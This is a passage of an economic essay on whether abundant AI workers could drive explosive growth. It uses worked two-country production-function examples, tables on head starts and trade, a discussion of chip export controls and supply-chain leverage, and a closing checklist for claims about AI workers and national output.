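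The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* includes the objection that producing 30 times as much GDP would take more of the resources now in use than the world has. Binder's figures for oil support this. But a thirtyfold increase is about five doublings away, and the economy could change its fuels and materials before then. The objection is therefore stronger against decades of rapid growth than against the first two or three doublings.

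Permits and slow adoption by firms would also push the dates back. Binder argues that a ban in one American state would only send the factories to another, and that countries would also be tempted to take factories banned elsewhere. But Binder underestimates the power of countries that control scarce inputs. An automated economy needs ASML's machines, Japanese machine tool controls and Chinese magnets until it can make its own, so a few governments could delay its expansion for years.

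### What would prevent it

Rapid growth can't begin if people still have to do a large share of the physical work. Binder argues that a few remaining human tasks wouldn't matter much, because workers freed from other jobs could do them. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers.

By the same arithmetic, if people had to do half of all tasks, production could at most double. An economy with unlimited AI workers and no capable robots would be in roughly this position. The calculation also assumes that office workers can learn the remaining jobs and will move to where they are. Jones and Tonetti expect such bottlenecks to keep growth from accelerating quickly, even after machines do most tasks.

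Binder thinks an AI system that could do every remote job could also control a robot, and notes that people have done skilled work through remote-controlled machines since the 1940s, which supports the idea that software is the main obstacle. But those machines were expensive and did narrow jobs, and Tesla's trouble with the hands and gears of its Optimus robot suggests that making hardware cheap and durable is a separate problem. If robots cost more to build and maintain than their work is worth, the income from that work won't cover replacing them, however well AI controls them.

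A lasting international ban could also prevent rapid growth, but only if it covered every country able to build an automated economy. A lasting decision to consume most of the output could prevent it too. Vasco Grilo, sharing an interview with Binder (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*), wrote that Binder's work shows such growth is possible but gives very little information about how likely it is. That seems right, because input-output tables record what industries need, not what governments will permit or when robots will be good enough.

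## Working out what extra AI workers are worth to two countries

Suppose country A has far more AI workers than country B, while B has twice A's machines, buildings and manual labor. The numbers for both countries are invented to show how the steps of an estimate fit together. They aren't a forecast for the United States and China.

### Matching an AI lead with factories

Output in both countries follows the production function that gives the output ceiling, with half of income going to physical input at the start. Each country's people already do one unit of cognitive work. Country A has one unit of physical input, and its AI workers raise its total cognitive work to 10 units. Country B has two units of physical input.

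With an elasticity of substitution of 0.6, A produces 2.11. B needs 2.2 units of cognitive work to match that, so its AI workers have to supply 1.2 units, compared with nine for A's. With 4.4 units of cognitive work, B produces 2.83, the most A could produce with unlimited AI workers and no new physical capital.

If the elasticity is 1.5, A produces 3.9 and B needs 6.8 units to match it. A's output then has no ceiling, so B can't count on keeping up with A by adding a fixed number of AI workers.

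| Elasticity | A's output | Cognitive work B needs to match it | A's ceiling | Cognitive work B needs to match the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.1 | 1.35 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 2.11 | 2.2 | 2.83 | 4.4 |
| 0.75 | 2.55 | 3.3 | 8.00 | 114 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 5.0 | none | – |
| 1.5 | 3.9 | 6.8 | none | – |

B needs less cognitive work than A at every elasticity. Even if the two inputs were perfect substitutes, B would need nine units where A needs ten. The stronger claim, that B can match anything A does with a modest number of AI workers, depends heavily on the elasticity. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.75 increases the cognitive work B needs to match A's ceiling from 4.4 units to 114.

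The physical share of income also matters. If it is two-thirds, which fits American data better, and the elasticity is 0.6, B needs only 1.07 units to match A's ten, which means it needs hardly any AI workers.

The same formula gives the value of extra AI workers in each country. With the elasticity at 0.6 and the two countries level at 2.11, one more unit of cognitive work adds 0.035 to A's output and 0.38 to B's. The extra unit is worth about 11 times as much in B, which has more factories and fewer AI workers.

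### Letting physical capital grow

A could still benefit from its lead if it automates physical work first. Suppose robots can do all the physical work in both countries and each has plenty of AI workers, so that output grows in proportion to physical capital. As in the earlier growth calculations, each country's first doubling of output takes longer than its later ones.

B starts one doubling ahead. A can overtake B for good only if A's head start is longer than the time one later doubling takes plus any extra time A's first doubling takes.

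| Case | A's first doubling | B's first doubling | Each later doubling | Head start A needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same speed | 4 years | 4 years | 2 years | over 2 years |
| B's machine tool makers speed up its start | 5 years | 3 years | 2 years | over 4 years |
| A's better AI speeds up its start | 3 years | 5 years | 2 years | any |
| Same speed, faster later growth | 4 years | 4 years | 1 year | over 1 year |

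If B had 2.4 times as much physical capital as A, which is roughly China's lead over the United States after correcting for prices, the figure in the first row would rise from two years to two and a half.

The head start here is how much earlier one country automates its physical work than the other, which may be less than its lead in AI. If A gets the best AI two years before B but both get good robots in the same year, A's only possible gain in this calculation is a faster first doubling.

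Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. This holds once both countries are growing that fast. But if the first doubling takes four years, the leader has at most about 1.4 times its original capital when the follower starts, which wouldn't make up for having started with half the follower's capital.

### Selling AI services and buying machines

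So far each country has used only its own inputs. Trade changes the result because A's extra AI workers are worth much more in B. Suppose A can rent them to B, the elasticity is 0.6, and B has the 2.2 units of cognitive work that put it level with A. The two countries' combined output is then highest when A sends 5.9 of its 10 units to work in B's factories and offices.

| | A's income | B's income | Total |
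|---|---|---|---|
| No trade | 2.11 | 2.11 | 4.22 |
| Trade, A's AI companies compete on price | 2.43 | 2.74 | 5.17 |
| Trade, one AI company takes the whole gain | 3.06 | 2.11 | 5.17 |

Trade raises total output by 22%, and two-thirds of production then takes place in B. How the two countries split the gain depends on competition among A's AI companies. If they undercut each other until the price equals what the last unit of AI work adds, B gets two-thirds of the gain.

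Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, reaches much the same view without a calculation in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He considers a scenario in which the United States leads in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost. Most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere, so American AI systems would, for example, tell German workers how to build robots with German machines. Davidson therefore expects most manufacturing to happen outside the United States. The first generations of self-replicating robots would also start out abroad and build their successors there.

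A could spend what it earns from renting out AI workers on machines. In the competitive case it earns 0.70 this way, or 29% of its income. Every machine it buys from B raises its own physical input and leaves B with one fewer, so trade can slowly turn an AI lead into an industrial one. The pace depends on how many machines B's makers can deliver, and they already have a long queue of orders. A's companies could also buy factories in B and keep them there, though B's government could tax those factories or stop their exports.

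Either country can cut off the trade in AI services. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how American export controls have spread from chips to remote cloud computing and, in 2026, to Anthropic's most advanced models. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), the sudden shutoff of Claude Fable 5 made open-weight models more attractive, because nobody can revoke access to a model that runs on the user's own machines. A country that withholds AI services may therefore lead its customers to stop relying on them.

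If trade stops, A also loses equipment, some of which it needs to run AI workers. Matty Zhao of Bank of America Securities, quoted in KrASIA's *Chinese suppliers set to gain from global AI boom despite trade tensions*, says Chinese suppliers of power equipment deliver in under a year, compared with two to three years for American, European, Japanese and Korean suppliers. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimate that a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value, which is more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost it.

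In the example, ending trade lowers B's income by 23% and A's by 13%, assuming A keeps all its physical input. On that assumption, A seems to have the stronger bargaining position. If losing B's parts idled a fifth of A's plant, however, A's income would fall by 28%.

Davidson also considers whether one country could outgrow everyone else put together. In his simplest model an economy's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast and the gap keeps widening. Trade makes the trading bloc the unit that matters. A country with a quarter of world output can't outgrow the other three-quarters if they trade with each other, but one with more than half could. Davidson thinks the United States might get there, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about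 70%. (Eight times 25% is obviously not 70%. The figure works if the ratio of American output to everyone else's rises eightfold.)

He is less sure that the leader could stop others from copying its technology. That would take a large, coordinated effort, and the government would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make. He thinks the most likely such effort would be the United States and its allies extending today's chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

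### Whether an AI lead or an industrial lead counts for more

The case for putting AI first is that a country can turn a lead in AI workers into a lead in everything else. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, argued in a September 2025 interview with Rodriguez that superintelligent AI could control today's robots or coach unskilled workers by phone, and that whoever first built a robot economy that way would gain enormous economic and military advantages. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain lasting dominance became popular among American policymakers after the release of ChatGPT.

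Supporters of chip export controls often make a narrower claim. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that computing power is likely to decide the AI competition. He cited an estimate that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, would produce only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that even under very aggressive assumptions, Huawei's output would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, interviewed in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46*, similarly expects the contest to depend on who can build and install computing power around the world. None of this shows that computing power can replace factories, and Feith and McGuire are mainly concerned with who will have the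 best AI.

The two-country example supports their argument more than one might expect. B's AI workers must supply 14% as much work as A's for B to keep up, and China has about 14% as much AI computing power as the United States. The match is partly luck, because A's nine units are an invented figure. But if B's AI workers supplied only 2% as much work as A's, B's output would be 1.50, or 29% below A's. When both countries have few AI workers, withholding chips does hurt the country with more factories.

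The effect weakens as AI spreads. If both countries then had ten times as many AI workers, with the ratio still at 2%, B would be only 11% behind. So with an elasticity of 0.6, chip controls delay the industrial country more than they limit its output, and their value depends on how A uses the time.

Chinese companies also get around the controls. Feith cites a median estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power through 2025, and Chinese companies have rented more computing power abroad. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* adds that Chinese developers have responded to the shortage by building models that get more work from each chip. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that chips are not a permanent chokepoint.

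Rhodium Group argues that American policymakers have fixated on chips, cloud computing and models, where the United States is strong. China is becoming the place where companies assemble robots and other machines that use AI, and it controls enough magnets, batteries and raw materials to hold back American production of these machines. In an essay in Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, Paul Triolo also describes Beijing's controls on critical minerals as part of the leverage the two countries have over each other. He would keep the US chip controls but refine them.

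China needs foreign buyers, and much of its capacity could end up idle if rich countries shut out its connected devices, so Rhodium Group doesn't conclude that China will win. It also thinks the United States can match China's scale only together with its allies. Phillips-Robins and his coauthors, who want democracies to lead in computing power, similarly recommend a common industrial policy for the parts of the supply chain that democracies don't control.

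Davidson and Will MacAskill, also of Forethought, discussed the longer run in Forethought's January 2026 podcast episode *When will AI transform the physical world?* They asked why authoritarian states might have a structural advantage once AI starts to transform industry, and whether such a state could lose the race to AGI but still win the race to industrial dominance. One plausible advantage is that such a government can hold down consumption to reinvest more and override local opposition to factories and power lines. A democracy could also invest heavily, as the United States did in the Second World War, but its voters would have to accept it.

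They also discussed why having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology. Countries have recently taken about 30 years to double their output. This comparison works only if the larger economy is larger because it has better technology. American GDP is about eight times Britain's, or three doublings, which would imply a 90-year lead, but nobody thinks Britain is that far behind.

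Much of the dispute depends on whether the country that is behind gets similar AI in time. One reader, replying to Davidson under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, doubted that it would. The reader argued that a leader six months ahead would use its superintelligent AI to slow its rivals down, through political maneuvering or new weapons, and that rivals couldn't copy machines that no human understood. Davidson assumed that other countries could buy access to good AI or catch up once the leader's software progress slowed.

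If the reader is right, the table of head starts doesn't matter, because B never really starts. But that would take AI that can outmaneuver a nuclear-armed state within months, and there is little evidence for this so far. Without such AI, a lead of months looks too short, because A needs a head start of one to four years in most rows of the table. Rhodium Group expects China to match Mythos, the Anthropic model that alarmed both governments in April 2026, within months. An AI lead probably matters more if it brings capable robots years earlier or if the leader can deny AI to its rival. Otherwise, the country with more factories is in the better position.

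### A checklist for claims about AI workers and national output

Anyone who says that ten times as many AI workers will produce ten times the output, or that a country with seven times as many AI workers as another will produce seven times as much, should be able to answer these questions.

1. What does the number of AI workers count? It could be chips, running copies, hours or finished work. If AI workers do a tenth as much cognitive work as people do, doubling their number raises total cognitive work by only 9%.
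2. Does physical input rise as well? In the formula, output rises tenfold with a tenfold rise in cognitive work only if physical input also rises tenfold, unless the physical share of income is close to zero.
3. What share of income does cognitive work earn at that point? A 1% increase in cognitive work raises output by about that share of 1%. For country A, with an elasticity of 0.6, the figure is 0.18%.
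4. Which elasticity does the claim assume, and what was the evidence for it? Try 0.3, 0.6 and something above 1. If the conclusion changes, the claim is mostly a claim about the elasticity.
5. Does anything appear twice, such as robots counted as both workers and capital?
6. By what date? A gain that needs new factories has to wait for construction, testing and the slow first doubling.
7. Is the gain in what the country produces or in what it earns? An AI company can earn its income at home from work done in factories abroad.
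8. Which imports does the gain depend on, and who could stop them? Work out the result again without those imports.
9. What do other countries do in the meantime? A forecast that one country will pull ahead has to say why its rivals can't buy, copy or build similar AI workers.
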